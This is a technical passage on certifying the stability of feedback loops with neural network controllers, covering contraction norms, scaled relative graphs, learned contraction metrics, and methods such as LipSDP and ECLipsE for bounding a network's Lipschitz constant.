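For x(k+1) = 0.5sin(x(k)) + u(k), where L_x = 0.5 and L_u = 1, this covers every network with L below 0.5. *Learning Constrained Adaptive Differentiable Predictive Control Policies with Guarantees* (Drgoňa, Tuor and Vrabie, 2022) uses contraction and Banach's theorem to derive sufficient stability conditions for linear plants with neural policies. It also uses Hoeffding's inequality to give a probabilistic guarantee. This guarantee can cover policies that fail a contraction condition, but it has some chance of being wrong.

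For a linear plant, L_x is ‖A‖ and L_u is ‖B‖, the largest singular values of A and B. Any loop that passes the direct test also passes the small-gain test. Starting from rest, the plant satisfies ‖x‖_T ≤ ‖A‖‖x‖_T + ‖B‖‖u‖_T, so its gain γ is at most ‖B‖/(1 − ‖A‖). The direct test, ‖A‖ + ‖B‖L < 1, rearranges to ‖B‖L/(1 − ‖A‖) < 1, which implies γL < 1. P = I/(‖B‖L) then solves the small-gain LMI.

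The reverse implication fails for plants with more than one state. The two-state plant has ‖A‖ = 2.12, so no controller passes the direct test, not even the zero controller, although the small-gain condition holds for any L below 0.121.

### Choosing the norm

The Euclidean norm is part of the problem, because a plant may bring trajectories together in one norm and at first drive them apart in another. Weighting the second state of this plant by 5 makes the length of a gap √(δx₁² + 25δx₂²). This lowers the sensitivity to the state from 2.12 to 0.74 but raises the sensitivity to the input from 1 to 5. The test now accepts L up to 0.052. No other weight does noticeably better.

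The remaining distance to 0.121 arises because the direct test adds two worst cases. It treats the gap that A stretches most as if it were aligned with the direction in which B pushes, but the two differ. Solving the LMI keeps A and B together and finds a matrix P that defines a norm, √(zᵀPz), in which the complete loop contracts at every step.

If A is stable, some matrix P satisfies Lyapunov's inequality AᵀPA ≺ P, which means that A shrinks every nonzero vector in the norm of P. L_x is therefore less than 1 in that norm, and any network with a small enough L passes the direct test.

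Mechanical systems need norms that mix their states. A simple discrete-time model of one contains the row

position(k+1) = position(k) + h · velocity(k),

where h is the sampling period. The length of this row, √(1 + h²), exceeds 1, so ‖A‖ does too. Moving a linear controller into the plant doesn't help, because the control input enters the velocity equation and leaves this row alone. Nor does changing the units of position and velocity separately, which only alters h. A suitable norm has to contain a product of position and velocity, as the quadratic Lyapunov function of a damped oscillator in these models does.

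### Continuous time, and norms that are cheap to check

In continuous time, the plant is ẋ = f(x, u), and contraction depends on how quickly a small gap changes length. Over a short time h, a closed loop with Jacobian J (the matrix of partial derivatives of ẋ with respect to x) multiplies a small gap by about I + hJ. The matrix measure is the resulting rate of growth,

μ(J) = lim (‖I + hJ‖ − 1)/h as h → 0 from above.

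In the Euclidean norm, the matrix measure of the Jacobian J equals the largest eigenvalue of (J + Jᵀ)/2. Unlike a norm, it can be negative, which makes it useful for proving contraction. For ẋ = −2x, the norm of the Jacobian is 2 and the measure is −2.

The closed loop's Jacobian is the plant's own Jacobian plus the controller's contribution, whose norm is at most L_u·L. The measure of a sum is at most the sum of the measures, and no measure exceeds the corresponding norm. So if

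μ(∂f/∂x) + L_u·L ≤ −c < 0

at every state and input, the distance between any two trajectories shrinks at least as fast as e^(−ct). For ẋ = −2x + π(x), any L below 2 is enough.

*Incremental stability in p=1 and p=∞* (Kuang and Lin, 2026) studies two alternatives to the Euclidean norm. The 1-norm of a vector is the sum of the absolute values of its entries, and the ∞-norm is the largest absolute value. The matrix measure for the ∞-norm is the largest row sum, where each sum adds the diagonal entry, with its sign, to the absolute values of the other entries. The matrix measure for the 1-norm uses columns instead of rows.

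Their main theorem concerns weak contraction, where μ ≤ 0 and gaps may stay constant but never grow. In either of these norms, a Lipschitz vector field f is weakly contracting exactly when

f(x) = −cx + φ(x)

for some c ≥ 0 and some φ with Lipschitz constant at most c. One direction is the test above. For the other, choose c large enough that adding it makes every diagonal entry of the Jacobian nonnegative. The measure and the norm differ only in how they treat negative diagonal entries, so for φ they coincide, and μ(Df) ≤ 0 becomes ‖Dφ‖ ≤ c.

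In these two norms, splitting a system into decay and a Lipschitz-bounded remainder loses nothing if the split is chosen correctly. This is not true in the Euclidean norm. The rotation ẋ₁ = −x₂, ẋ₂ = x₁ keeps all distances constant, so it is weakly contracting. But adding cx to its right-hand side gives a map with Lipschitz constant √(c² + 1), which is larger than c for every c.

The bound is also quick to compute in the 1-norm or ∞-norm. If d is the size of the largest matrix, bounding a network's Lipschitz constant by the product of its layer norms takes on the order of d² operations in these norms, about as many as running the network once. The Euclidean product takes about d³, and semidefinite programming takes roughly d^3.5. The product can be far above the true constant, so Kuang and Lin train their networks with activation functions chosen to keep it tight. Reusing a Euclidean bound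 computed for another purpose works poorly because converting it to the ∞-norm can multiply it by the square root of the number of states.

Fewer systems contract in a weighted 1-norm or ∞-norm than in a weighted Euclidean norm. For a linear system with two states and a diagonalisable matrix, Kuang and Lin prove that some weighted 1-norm or ∞-norm makes it weakly contracting exactly when its eigenvalues α ± βi satisfy |β| ≤ −α. This means the system must decay at least as fast as it oscillates, which corresponds to a damping ratio of at least 0.71. A system with eigenvalues −1 ± 2i is stable and contracts in a weighted Euclidean norm, but not in any weighted 1-norm or ∞-norm.

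Lightly damped structures and vehicles are therefore poor candidates. Kuang and Lin's physical explanation is that mechanical energy doesn't change when the axes rotate, and of these norms only the Euclidean one is also unchanged. The ∞-norm is better suited to networks of agents. In one of their experiments, four agents adjust their opinions towards those of their neighbours, and the decay in each row of the Jacobian is at least as large as the combined influence of the neighbours.

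### What the trajectories converge to

When neither the plant nor the controller changes over time, a contracting loop has a single equilibrium x̄, and Banach's theorem also limits how far the end of a finite simulation can be from it. If each step multiplies gaps by at most q < 1, then

‖x(k) − x̄‖ ≤ q/(1 − q) · ‖x(k) − x(k−1)‖.

For example, the loop x(k+1) = 0.5x(k) − 0.3tanh(x(k)) + 0.1 passes the direct test with q = 0.8. Starting from 0, the state moves to 0.1 and then to 0.120. The last step was 0.020 long, so the equilibrium is guaranteed to lie within 0.08 of 0.120. It is actually at about 0.125, so the bound is loose.

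A time-varying component can remove the equilibrium, as in the counterexample by Wang and colleagues,

x(k+1) = (0.5 + β(k))x(k) + b,

where β(k) is 0.2 at even k and 0.1 at odd k. If the state converged to a point with b = 1, the even steps would require x = 0.7x + 1, so x = 3.33, and the odd steps would require x = 0.6x + 1, so x = 2.5. No point satisfies both.

We can explain the cycle between 2.76 and 2.93 by looking at two steps at a time. From an even k, the state moves to 0.7x + 1 and then to 0.6(0.7x + 1) + 1 = 0.42x + 1.6. This two-step map is the same every time, so Banach's theorem applies to it, and its fixed point is the lower value, 1.6/0.58 ≈ 2.76. By the same reasoning, if the components of a contracting loop repeat with a fixed period, all its trajectories approach one periodic trajectory.

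Without periodicity, we can ask at most that trajectories stay bounded, and contraction alone doesn't ensure this either, as the loop x(k+1) = 0.5x(k) + k showed. If a loop shrinks the gap between trajectories by a factor q at every step, its trajectories stay bounded when a state at the origin moves at most a fixed distance s in one step. Comparing x(k) with the origin gives ‖x(k+1)‖ ≤ q‖x(k)‖ + s, so the state eventually comes arbitrarily close to the ball of radius s/(1 − q) around the origin. For q = 0.7 and s = 1, the radius is 3.33.

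If an uncertain component has memory, its constraint may hold only as a running total. Slack from early steps could then offset a large violation much later, while the biases keep acting on the loop. Wang and colleagues rule this out by weighting step k in the total by ρ^(−k), with ρ < 1, so that later steps count for more. They prove that each trajectory stays in a bounded region if the component satisfies this stricter constraint and maps zero to zero, and no disturbance acts. Constraints that hold at every step, like the one for β(k), automatically satisfy the weighted version.

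### Gain and phase in one picture

An incremental gain records how large the output's response to a change can be, but not whether the response reinforces the change or opposes it. A scaled relative graph records both. Take two inputs to a system, with difference δu, and the corresponding outputs, with difference δy. Plot a point in the complex plane at distance ‖δy‖/‖δu‖ from the origin and at an angle θ from the positive real axis, where

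cos θ = ⟨δu, δy⟩ / (‖δu‖‖δy‖)

and ⟨δu, δy⟩ is the sum over time of the products of the two signals. Plot its mirror image below the axis as well. The scaled relative graph is the set of these points for all pairs of inputs. Ryu, Hannah and Yin introduced it to study optimisation algorithms, and Chaffey and colleagues brought it to feedback systems in 2021. For a linear system, they derive it from the Nyquist diagram, the standard plot of a frequency response in the complex plane.

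Familiar properties confine the graph to particular regions of the complex plane. A Lipschitz bound L confines it to the disc of radius L around the origin. Incremental passivity, which in essence means that the output never changes in the opposite direction to the input, confines it to the right half-plane. For a scalar function with slopes between a and b, the graph lies in the disc whose diameter runs from a to b on the real axis. For tanh, the diameter runs from 0 to 1, and the area is a quarter of that of the disc given by its Lipschitz constant alone.

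Feedback stability becomes a question of whether two regions stay apart. Invert the plant, so that it maps x to u, and draw the graph of this inverse. Draw the controller's graph next to it, scaled by a factor t that grows from 0 to 1. If the two remain apart by a fixed margin throughout, the loop has a finite incremental gain from a disturbance at the plant's input to the state. The gain is at most 1 divided by the distance between the graphs at t = 1. (One of the two regions must also contain the vertical segment between each of its points and the point's mirror image, as any disc does.)

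For the plant x(k+1) = 0.5x(k) + u(k), the inverse is u(k) = x(k+1) − 0.5x(k). Shifting a signal by one step leaves its energy unchanged, so the graph of the shift lies on the unit circle. Subtracting 0.5x moves that circle left by 0.5, so the inverse plant's graph lies on a circle of radius 1 centred at −0.5, which crosses the real axis at −1.5 and 0.5.

The small-gain condition is that a disc of radius L around the origin fits inside this circle, which it does for L < 0.5. At L = 0.3 the distance is 0.2 and the gain bound is 5, the same value as in the energy argument. The general formula for the bound is γ/(1 − γL).

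The circle criterion instead uses the smaller disc given by the controller's slope bounds. If the slopes lie between −1.4 and 0, the disc runs from −1.4 to 0 and stays 0.1 away from the circle. The loop is then stable with incremental gain at most 10, even though the controller's Lipschitz constant may be nearly three times the small-gain limit. The gain is exactly 10 for u = −1.4x. The passivity theorem requires the controller's graph to lie in the left half-plane and the inverse plant's graph to lie strictly to the right of it. The loop is then stable for any finite L. The theorem does not apply to this plant, because its circle extends to −1.5.

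The two regions must be separated by a fixed positive distance. The 2021 theorem required only that they not intersect, and assumed a finite incremental gain for just one component. Chaffey and colleagues' 2024 paper corrects both assumptions and shows why with the example y = −arctan(e), where e = u − y. Between any two distinct points, the slope of arctan is below 1 in magnitude, so the graph never contains the critical point −1, but it comes arbitrarily close. The loop equation becomes u = y − tan(y), so u barely changes with y near zero. An input of size 0.001 produces an output of size 0.14, and the ratio of output to input grows without limit as the input shrinks. For the same reason, L_x + L_u·L must be strictly below 1 in a contraction test.

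The corrected proof raises t in steps small enough for the incremental small-gain theorem to apply to the feedback added at each step. Because one gain bound holds for all t, the steps can all be the same size, so finitely many of them reach t = 1.

Chen and colleagues extend the method to plants that are not stable on their own, such as an integrator, which accumulates its input. They define a second kind of graph from signals cut off at each finite time, so a signal that grows without bound still contributes points to it. Their theorem also drops the requirement about vertical segments.

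### Metrics that vary with the state

A single norm may fail for a nonlinear loop, because a combination of states that shrinks in one region may grow in another. A contraction metric replaces the fixed matrix P with a matrix M(x) that depends on the state, and measures a small gap δx between states as √(δxᵀM(x)δx). The distance between two states is the length of the shortest path between them under this metric. For smooth systems in continuous time, a suitable metric exists if and only if the system is incrementally exponentially stable, according to *A Theoretical Overview of Neural Contraction Metrics for Learning-based Control* (Tsukamoto, Chung and colleagues, 2021).

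The same paper shows where a Lipschitz bound enters. Suppose that an ideal controller makes the loop contract at rate c in some metric, and that a network imitates it with an error that grows by at most ε per unit of distance from the target trajectory. Let κ be the ratio between the largest and smallest eigenvalues that M takes anywhere. The distance to the target then still shrinks, up to a residual error, if

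c − L_u·ε·√κ > 0.

This resembles re-centring, with a nonlinear controller in place of the matrix K. The factor √κ makes the condition stricter when the metric weights directions unevenly. With c = 1, L_u = 1 and κ = 25, the error slope must stay below 0.2. Any constant part of the imitation error adds to the disturbance, so the state ends up in a tube around the target. Tsukamoto and colleagues assume a value for ε and argue that training can achieve it empirically, so the guarantee is conditional until someone proves a bound on the difference between the two controllers.

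Li, Zhong and colleagues (2025), in *Neural Contraction Metrics with Formal Guarantees for Discrete-Time Nonlinear Dynamical Systems*, verify the metric itself. They first use a Lyapunov function to prove that trajectories never leave a given region. A second network R(x) defines the metric M(x) = mI + R(x)ᵀR(x), with m > 0, which is positive definite for any weights. During training, they search for pairs of nearby states that violate the contraction inequality and adjust R to remove the violations. The program α,β-CROWN then checks the inequality for all nearby pairs. It computes a guaranteed bound over a box of states and, if the bound is inconclusive, splits the box and tries again. Because the inequality compares pairs of states instead of using derivatives, it also applies to ReLU controllers, whose slope can jump.

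All four test systems have two states. The percentages below are the verified region's share of the region the Lyapunov function had already certified. The constant metric is the matrix of a quadratic Lyapunov function.

| System | Learned metric | Constant metric | Verification time, learned metric |
|---|---|---|---|
| Van der Pol oscillator | 100% | 33.7% | 109 seconds |
| Polynomial system | 92.8% | 13.8% | 290 seconds |
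| Two-machine power system | 100% | 31.3% | 62 seconds |
| Inverted pendulum with neural controller | 88.6% | none | 5.8 hours |

The pendulum is the only one of the four with a neural controller, and Li and colleagues describe the result as the first verified contraction region for such a loop. If one constant metric fails, another may still work. But an inverted pendulum falls over without control, so every network here would fail the direct Lipschitz test without re-centring. A contraction region can also be verified when no global proof exists. For example, a loop with two equilibria can't contract everywhere, because the distance between them stays constant, but it may contract throughout a large region around one of them.

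Learned metrics take a lot of computation to verify because the verifier must cover pairs of states, which doubles the dimension of the search. The verifier splits boxes in four dimensions for the pendulum and would need twelve for a system with six states. By contrast, the small-gain LMI for six states and two control inputs has eight rows. An engineer who retrains the controller must also verify the old metric again for the new network.

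## How the Lipschitz constant of a network is bounded

The certificates described so far take the bound L as given. A feedforward network built from standard layers always has a finite Lipschitz constant, but ordinary training leaves its value unknown, as the review *Lipschitz Thinking* (2026) points out. An engineer has to compute a bound from the trained weights. Methods range from multiplying a few matrix norms to solving a semidefinite program with one unknown for every neuron. If the resulting bound is loose, a stable loop can fail the small-gain test.

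### Why the exact constant is hard to compute

A ReLU network with one hidden layer computes π(x) = W₂φ(W₁x + b₁) + b₂. Each neuron is either on, with slope 1, or off, with slope 0. As long as no neuron switches, the network is affine and its Jacobian is W₂GW₁, where G is the diagonal matrix of the neurons' slopes. The Lipschitz constant is the largest norm of W₂GW₁ over the on/off patterns that some region of inputs produces. With 64 neurons there may be as many as 2⁶⁴ patterns, or about 1.8 × 10¹⁹.

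No known shortcut avoids this search in general, and a problem about graphs shows why. Any connected graph defines a network with one input for each edge and one ReLU neuron for each node. Each input enters the neuron at one end of its edge with weight 1 and the neuron at the other end with weight −1, and the output is the sum of all the neurons. The slope of the output with respect to an edge's input is ±1 if exactly one of the two end neurons is on, and 0 otherwise. The squared length of the gradient is therefore the number of edges between "on" and "off" nodes, and the square of the Lipschitz constant is the largest number of edges that a division of the nodes into two groups can cut.

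Finding this number is the max-cut problem, which is NP-hard, so no polynomial-time algorithm for it is known. Sbihi, Jan and Couellan (2024), in *MIQCQP reformulation of the ReLU neural networks Lipschitz constant estimation problem*, note that computing the exact constant is NP-hard even with one hidden layer, and that for ReLU networks even computing a tight estimate is NP-hard.

### Sampled slopes are lower bounds

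The steepest slope in a sample of inputs can't serve as L, as noted earlier, because it is only a lower bound on the Lipschitz constant. It can also be far too low. The network

π(x) = 50 relu(x) − 50 relu(x − 0.001)

has slope 50 between 0 and 0.001 and slope 0 everywhere else. If we sample a thousand random points between −5 and 5, then about nine times in ten every measured slope is 0.

Searching for steep points can underestimate the Lipschitz constant, just as random sampling can. Fazlyab and colleagues raise this objection to SeqLip, an estimator by Virmaux and Scaman that uses a greedy search. Luo, McDermott and O'Riordan (2026), in *Lipschitz Continuity in Deep Learning*, use gradient ascent more safely, to check numerically the constants they have already proved for individual activation functions.

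Lower bounds are still useful alongside a proven upper bound L, because the true constant lies between them. If the steepest slope found is 1.9 and L is 2, a better method can lower L by at most 5 per cent.

### The product of layer norms

The cheapest upper bound is the product of the norms of the weight matrices,

L = ‖W₁‖ · ‖W₂‖ · … ,

where ‖W‖ is the largest singular value. Each layer multiplies the length of a change by at most its norm, and ReLU and tanh never increase the distance between two values. This was also the earliest bound, which *Scalable Lipschitz Estimation for CNNs* (2024) traces to Szegedy and colleagues.

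Luo and colleagues prove that the sigmoid's Lipschitz constant is 1/4, correcting earlier work that gave it as 1. An engineer can therefore divide the product by 4 for every sigmoid layer, which lowers the bound by a factor of 64 for three such layers.

Programs for large networks usually estimate ‖W‖ by power iteration, which repeatedly applies W and its transpose to a vector. The estimate approaches the largest singular value from below, so after finitely many steps it may be slightly too small to serve as the upper bound a proof needs. The matrices of a typical controller are small enough for a full singular value decomposition, which largely avoids this problem.

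The product is often far too large because it is computed as if the change each layer amplifies most were also the change the next layer amplifies most. *Improved Scalable Lipschitz Bounds for Deep Neural Networks* (Syed and Hu, 2025) observes that the product bound holds for every activation function with Lipschitz constant 1, so it does not use the fact that ReLU and tanh never decrease.

### LipSDP, with one multiplier for each neuron

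Fazlyab and colleagues use that fact in LipSDP, a semidefinite program that has become the standard against which later papers measure their bounds. Take two inputs that differ by δx. Write δv = W₁δx for the resulting change in the neurons' inputs and δw for the change in their outputs. The slope restriction again gives each neuron i the quadratic constraint

δwᵢ(δvᵢ − δwᵢ) ≥ 0.

Multiply each of these inequalities by 2tᵢ, where tᵢ ≥ 0 is a number still to be chosen, and add them up. If T is the diagonal matrix of the multipliers tᵢ, the sum is

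2δwᵀT(W₁δx − δw) ≥ 0.

We want to show that the output change W₂δw satisfies ‖W₂δw‖² ≤ ρ‖δx‖² for some number ρ. It is enough to find multipliers for which

‖W₂δw‖² − ρ‖δx‖² + 2δwᵀT(W₁δx − δw) ≤ 0

for all vectors δx and δw, including pairs that the network never produces. For pairs that the network does produce, the last term is nonnegative, so the first two terms together cannot be positive. The left side is quadratic, so the condition is a matrix inequality:

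[ −ρI,  W₁ᵀT ;  TW₁,  W₂ᵀW₂ − 2T ] ⪯ 0,

where ⪯ 0 means that the matrix has no positive eigenvalue. The weights are known numbers, and the matrix is linear in ρ and T. A solver can therefore find the smallest possible ρ, and the bound is L = √ρ.

For deeper networks, each hidden layer contributes its own sum of neuron inequalities. With two hidden layers and output weights W₃, the matrix becomes

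[ −ρI,  W₁ᵀT₁,  0 ;  T₁W₁,  −2T₁,  W₂ᵀT₂ ;  0,  T₂W₂,  W₃ᵀW₃ − 2T₂ ] ⪯ 0.

The matrix has one row for each input and each hidden neuron. A controller with six inputs and two hidden layers of 64 neurons gives 134 rows and 128 multipliers.

The LipSDP bound is never looser than the product of norms. Syed and Hu show that one choice of multipliers satisfying the inequality gives this product, and the solver minimises the bound over all such choices.

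The same program can bound the remainder r(x) = π(x) − Kx that re-centring leaves. We only have to replace W₂δw by W₂δw − Kδx in the first term. For the controller π(x) = −tanh(1.4x) and K = −0.7, the condition is

[ 0.49 − ρ,  1.4t − 0.7 ;  1.4t − 0.7,  1 − 2t ] ⪯ 0.

With t = 0.5, every entry except the first is zero, so ρ = 0.49 and L = 0.7. The triangle inequality gives 1.4 + 0.7 = 2.1.

### Two neurons that cancel

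The network relu(x) − relu(x) is zero for every input, so its Lipschitz constant is 0. Its weights are W₁ = (1, 1)ᵀ and W₂ = (1, −1), each of norm √2, so the product bound is 2.

For LipSDP, set both multipliers to 1 and ρ to 1. The left side of the condition is then

(δw₁ − δw₂)² − δx² + 2δw₁(δx − δw₁) + 2δw₂(δx − δw₂),

which simplifies to −(δx − δw₁ − δw₂)². This is never positive, so L = 1 is a valid bound. No other multipliers can prove a smaller one. The changes δx = 1, δw₁ = 1 and δw₂ = 0 satisfy both neuron inequalities, and they change the output by 1.

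In the actual network those changes never occur, because the two neurons have the same input and therefore always have the same slope. LipSDP has a separate inequality for each neuron and none linking them, so it allows one neuron to be on while the other is off. The product bound of 2 allows still more, and would be exact if one neuron could have slope 1 while the other had slope −1, as in |x + 1| − |x − 1|, which has the same weights but a different activation function.

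Part of this gap is unavoidable for any method that ignores the biases. The network relu(x) − relu(x − 1) has the same weights, but between 0 and 1 only its first neuron is active, so its Lipschitz constant is 1. A bound computed from the weights alone must hold for both networks, so it can't be below 1.

LipSDP can also exceed the worst case over independent slopes. For a triangle graph, the max-cut construction gives

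π(x) = relu(x₁ − x₃) + relu(x₂ − x₁) + relu(x₃ − x₂).

At most two of the triangle's three edges can be cut, so the true constant is √2 (about 1.41), and no choice of neuron slopes between 0 and 1 gives a larger value. LipSDP gives a bound of 1.5, and the product of norms gives 3. Some gap has to appear for some networks, because a polynomial-time program that always returned the exact constant would solve max-cut.

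In one of the main experiments on LipSDP, Fazlyab and colleagues compare their bounds with the norm of the multiplied weights, ‖W₂W₁‖ for one hidden layer, which they call a lower bound on the network's Lipschitz constant. This norm is a lower bound on anything LipSDP can return, because the identity function is also an activation with slopes in [0, 1], but it can exceed the network's own constant. Sbihi and colleagues use the network relu(x − 1) − relu(1 − x), which equals x − 1 for every x and so has constant 1, whereas ‖W₂W₁‖ and the LipSDP bound are both 2. Fazlyab and colleagues report that their bounds nearly coincide with the true constant for networks trained to recognise handwritten digits, but the comparison supports only the weaker conclusion that LipSDP came close to the best bound that the weights alone can give.

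### Three variants, one of them invalid

Fazlyab and colleagues published LipSDP in three versions. LipSDP-Neuron is the program just derived. LipSDP-Layer uses a single multiplier for all the neurons of a layer. LipSDP-Network adds multipliers for pairs of neurons, about n²/2 of them for n neurons, and was supposed to be the most accurate.

LipSDP-Network is not valid. Pauli, Koch and colleagues (2020) showed this in *Training robust neural networks using Lipschitz bounds* with a network of two tanh neurons that closely follows cosine between −π/2 and π/2. The network's steepest slope is about 0.93, but LipSDP-Network accepts any L above zero as a Lipschitz bound.

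The pair multipliers rest on the inequality

(δw₁ − δw₂)((δv₁ − δv₂) − (δw₁ − δw₂)) ≥ 0.

The same inequality without the δs holds for the inputs v₁ and v₂ and outputs w₁ and w₂ of two neurons in a single run, because it compares two points on one activation curve. The inequality for the difference between two runs involves four points on the curve, and the slope restriction doesn't imply it. Pauli and colleagues give a ReLU counterexample in which one neuron's input rises from −1.5 to 0 and the other's from 0 to 1. The outputs then change by 0 and 1, so the left side is −1 × (0.5 + 1) = −1.5.

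This error could go unnoticed in a test on the two cancelling neurons, relu(x) − relu(x), because LipSDP-Network gives the correct Lipschitz constant, 0. But it also gives 0 for relu(x) − relu(x − 1), whose Lipschitz constant is 1.

Restricting T to diagonal matrices corrects the theorem. Xue, Lindemann and colleagues learned of the counterexample only after publishing *Chordal Sparsity for Lipschitz Constant Estimation of Deep Neural Networks* (2022), and added a footnote saying that in general only the diagonal case certifies a Lipschitz bound. Their experiments had shown the estimate falling by at least a factor of ten as they linked more neurons. Those lower estimates are not proven bounds, and neither are the LipSDP-Network results in the original paper. Engineers using older code should check which multipliers it allows.

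Of the two valid versions, LipSDP-Neuron can be much tighter. For example, suppose a controller has two separate channels. The first multiplies its input by 10 before the ReLU and by 0.1 after it, and the second multiplies by 0.1 before and by 10 after. Each channel computes relu(xᵢ), so the true Lipschitz constant is 1, but the product of the layers' norms is 100. LipSDP gives a bound of 50 with one multiplier for the whole layer. With one multiplier per neuron, it gives a bound of 1, because the multipliers 0.01 and 100 compensate for the channels' different scales.

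Using one multiplier per layer saves little time, at least for a single wide layer. Fazlyab and colleagues measured the following times on a nine-core processor for networks with one hidden layer.

| Hidden neurons | LipSDP-Neuron | LipSDP-Layer |
|---|---|---|
| 500 | 5.2 seconds | 2.9 seconds |
| 1,000 | 28 seconds | 18 seconds |
| 2,000 | 201 seconds | 146 seconds |
| 3,000 | 735 seconds | 473 seconds |

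LipSDP-Layer has far fewer unknowns, but its matrix is the same size. Many controllers have at most a few hundred neurons, so a single bound takes seconds. Faster methods matter for larger networks, or when training requires recomputing the bound many times.

### Splitting the problem without losing precision

Fazlyab and colleagues handle very deep networks by cutting them into blocks, bounding each block with LipSDP and multiplying the results. Using blocks of five layers, they bounded a network of 500 hidden layers with 100 neurons each in about 12 minutes with LipSDP-Neuron, or 4 minutes with LipSDP-Layer. But at each cut, the method assumes, as the product of norms does, that the worst change leaving one block is also the worst change for the next. *Scalable Lipschitz Estimation for CNNs* also points out that cutting a network between layers doesn't help when individual layers are too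 wide.

Xue and colleagues use chordal decomposition to replace LipSDP's one large matrix constraint with many small ones, and they prove that the optimum stays the same. In LipSDP's matrix, each layer shares nonzero entries only with adjacent layers, so the nonzero entries form overlapping blocks along the diagonal. By a theorem on sparse matrices, such a matrix has no positive eigenvalue exactly when it is a sum of matrices that each occupy one block and have no positive eigenvalue, which lets each block have its own constraint. For a network with two inputs and 49 hidden layers of 50 neurons, the full matrix has 2,452 rows and the largest block has 100.

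Their program is much faster than plain LipSDP for networks deeper than about 20 layers. At ten layers or fewer it may not be faster, because creating and linking the small constraints also takes time. Most controllers are that shallow, so this method offers little benefit for them.

*Lipschitz constant estimation for general neural network architectures using control tools* (2024), by Pauli, Gramlich and Allgöwer, reaches a similar decomposition by treating the network as a dynamical system in which layer k corresponds to time step k. A small matrix condition then links each layer to the next. For fully connected networks, these conditions give the same bound as LipSDP.

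LipDiff, which Z. Wang, B. Hu and colleagues published in 2024, keeps LipSDP's large matrix but avoids the usual solvers, which need a lot of memory. LipSDP requires that the largest eigenvalue of this matrix not be positive. LipDiff replaces this requirement with a penalty on that eigenvalue. If the penalty is heavy enough, the minimum is unchanged. Software for training neural networks can then improve ρ and the multipliers by gradient steps. These steps approach the optimum gradually, so if they stop early, ρ may be larger than necessary, or the largest eigenvalue may still be slightly positive, in which case the result is not yet a proof.

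### Working through the network layer by layer

Xu and Sivaranjani (2024), in *ECLipsE*, choose the multipliers one layer at a time instead of all together. Their method rests on an exact rearrangement of LipSDP that has a simple geometric meaning. Suppose we know that whenever the network's input changes by δx, the outputs of layer k − 1 change by some δwₖ₋₁ with

δwₖ₋₁ᵀ Mₖ₋₁ δwₖ₋₁ ≤ ‖δx‖².

For a fixed size of δx, this confines δwₖ₋₁ to an ellipsoid. At the input we can take M₀ = I, which gives a ball. For any diagonal matrix Λₖ of positive multipliers, the slope restriction then confines the next layer's changes to the ellipsoid given by

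Mₖ = 2Λₖ − Λₖ Wₖ Mₖ₋₁⁻¹ Wₖᵀ Λₖ,

provided that Mₖ is positive definite. After the last hidden layer, L² is the largest eigenvalue of W M⁻¹ Wᵀ, where W contains the output weights and M describes the last ellipsoid. Choosing all the Λₖ together to minimise this number would give LipSDP's bound exactly.

ECLipsE chooses each Λₖ by solving a small semidefinite program that minimizes the largest change in the next layer's inputs. This is the same as LipSDP for one hidden layer, but the bound can be looser for deeper networks because the ellipsoid that is best for the next layer may not be best for the final output. Xu and Sivaranjani report bounds close to or better than those of earlier methods, with running times up to several thousand times shorter for deep networks, depending on which of their two algorithms is used. ECLipsE's bound can't be lower than the optimum of LipSDP-Neuron, because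 its multipliers also satisfy LipSDP's conditions. The only versions of LipSDP it can improve on are those that split the network into blocks or use one multiplier per layer.

Their faster algorithm, ECLipsE-Fast, solves no semidefinite program. It uses a single multiplier for each layer,

λₖ = 1/‖WₖMₖ₋₁⁻¹Wₖᵀ‖,

which doesn't depend on the next layer's weights. For the two cancelling neurons, this gives λ = 1/2 and L = √2, between LipSDP's 1 and the product bound of 2.

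Syed and Hu show that this multiplier is often not the best one. Their method ECLipsE-SN multiplies it by a number c between 0 and 2, which they find by trying several values. In the cancelling example the bound becomes √(2/c), which approaches LipSDP's value as c approaches 2. They also derive three formulas that give each neuron its own multiplier:

- ECLipsE-GC sets each neuron's multiplier from the sum of the absolute values in its row of WₖMₖ₋₁⁻¹Wₖᵀ.
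- ECLipsE-GCS rescales the rows and columns before taking these sums.
- ECLipsE-Shift handles the diagonal of the matrix separately and uses the norm only for the rest.

For the controller with two channels of opposite scaling, separate multipliers lower the bound from about 71 with ECLipsE-Fast to the true value of 1 with ECLipsE-GC at c = 1. Row sums work less well when a layer mixes many signals, because they add contributions that would partly cancel.

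Syed and Hu's published bounds show both effects. The digit networks in the table below have three layers and were trained on MNIST, a set of handwritten digit images. The random networks have 100 neurons per layer.

| Network | ECLipsE-Fast | SN | GC | GCS | Shift |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Digits, 100 neurons per layer | 18.79 | 17.40 | 18.23 | 17.71 | 17.32 |
| Digits, 400 neurons per layer | 19.92 | 19.04 | 21.38 | 19.92 | 18.92 |
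| Random, 20 layers | 0.31 | 0.31 | 0.30 | 0.33 | 0.31 |
| Random, 100 layers | 74.57 | 74.57 | 67.64 | 91.33 | 74.40 |

The best formula lowers the bound by 3 to 8 per cent for the digit networks and by about 9 per cent for the deepest random one. Which formula and which value of c work best depends on the network. Setting c to 1.3 lowers the bound on the digit networks but raises it on the random ones. All the formulas give valid upper bounds, so Syed and Hu suggest computing every bound and keeping the smallest. ECLipsE-GC and ECLipsE-GCS also run faster than ECLipsE-Fast, because adding up rows takes less computation than finding a largest singular value.

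The ellipsoid formula is also useful with the full LipSDP, because solvers stop at a finite accuracy (one part in a million in Xue and colleagues' experiments) and may return a ρ that is slightly too small. An engineer can divide the solver's multipliers by this ρ, put them into the formula and recompute L from the last ellipsoid. Apart from rounding error, the result is a valid bound as long as every Mₖ is positive definite.

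### Exact values and local bounds

The hardness result applies to networks in general, and the exact Lipschitz constant of a small controller can be much easier to compute. If the controller has one hidden layer of 64 neurons and the state has two entries, each neuron switches on or off along a line, and the 64 lines divide the plane into at most 2,081 regions. A program can compute the norm of W₂GW₁ for every region, and the largest of these norms is the exact Lipschitz constant. With six states there can be up to about 83 million regions, so the computation is still possible but slow, and further hidden layers divide the regions again.

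Mixed-integer programming searches the patterns without listing them all. It represents each ReLU by a variable that must be 0 or 1, and discards groups of patterns once it has shown that none of them can improve on the best one found. Jordan and Dimakis introduced an exact method of this kind in 2020 for the 1-norm and the ∞-norm. Sbihi and colleagues also give formulations for the Euclidean norm, but leave numerical tests to later work. The worst-case running time grows exponentially with the number of neurons.

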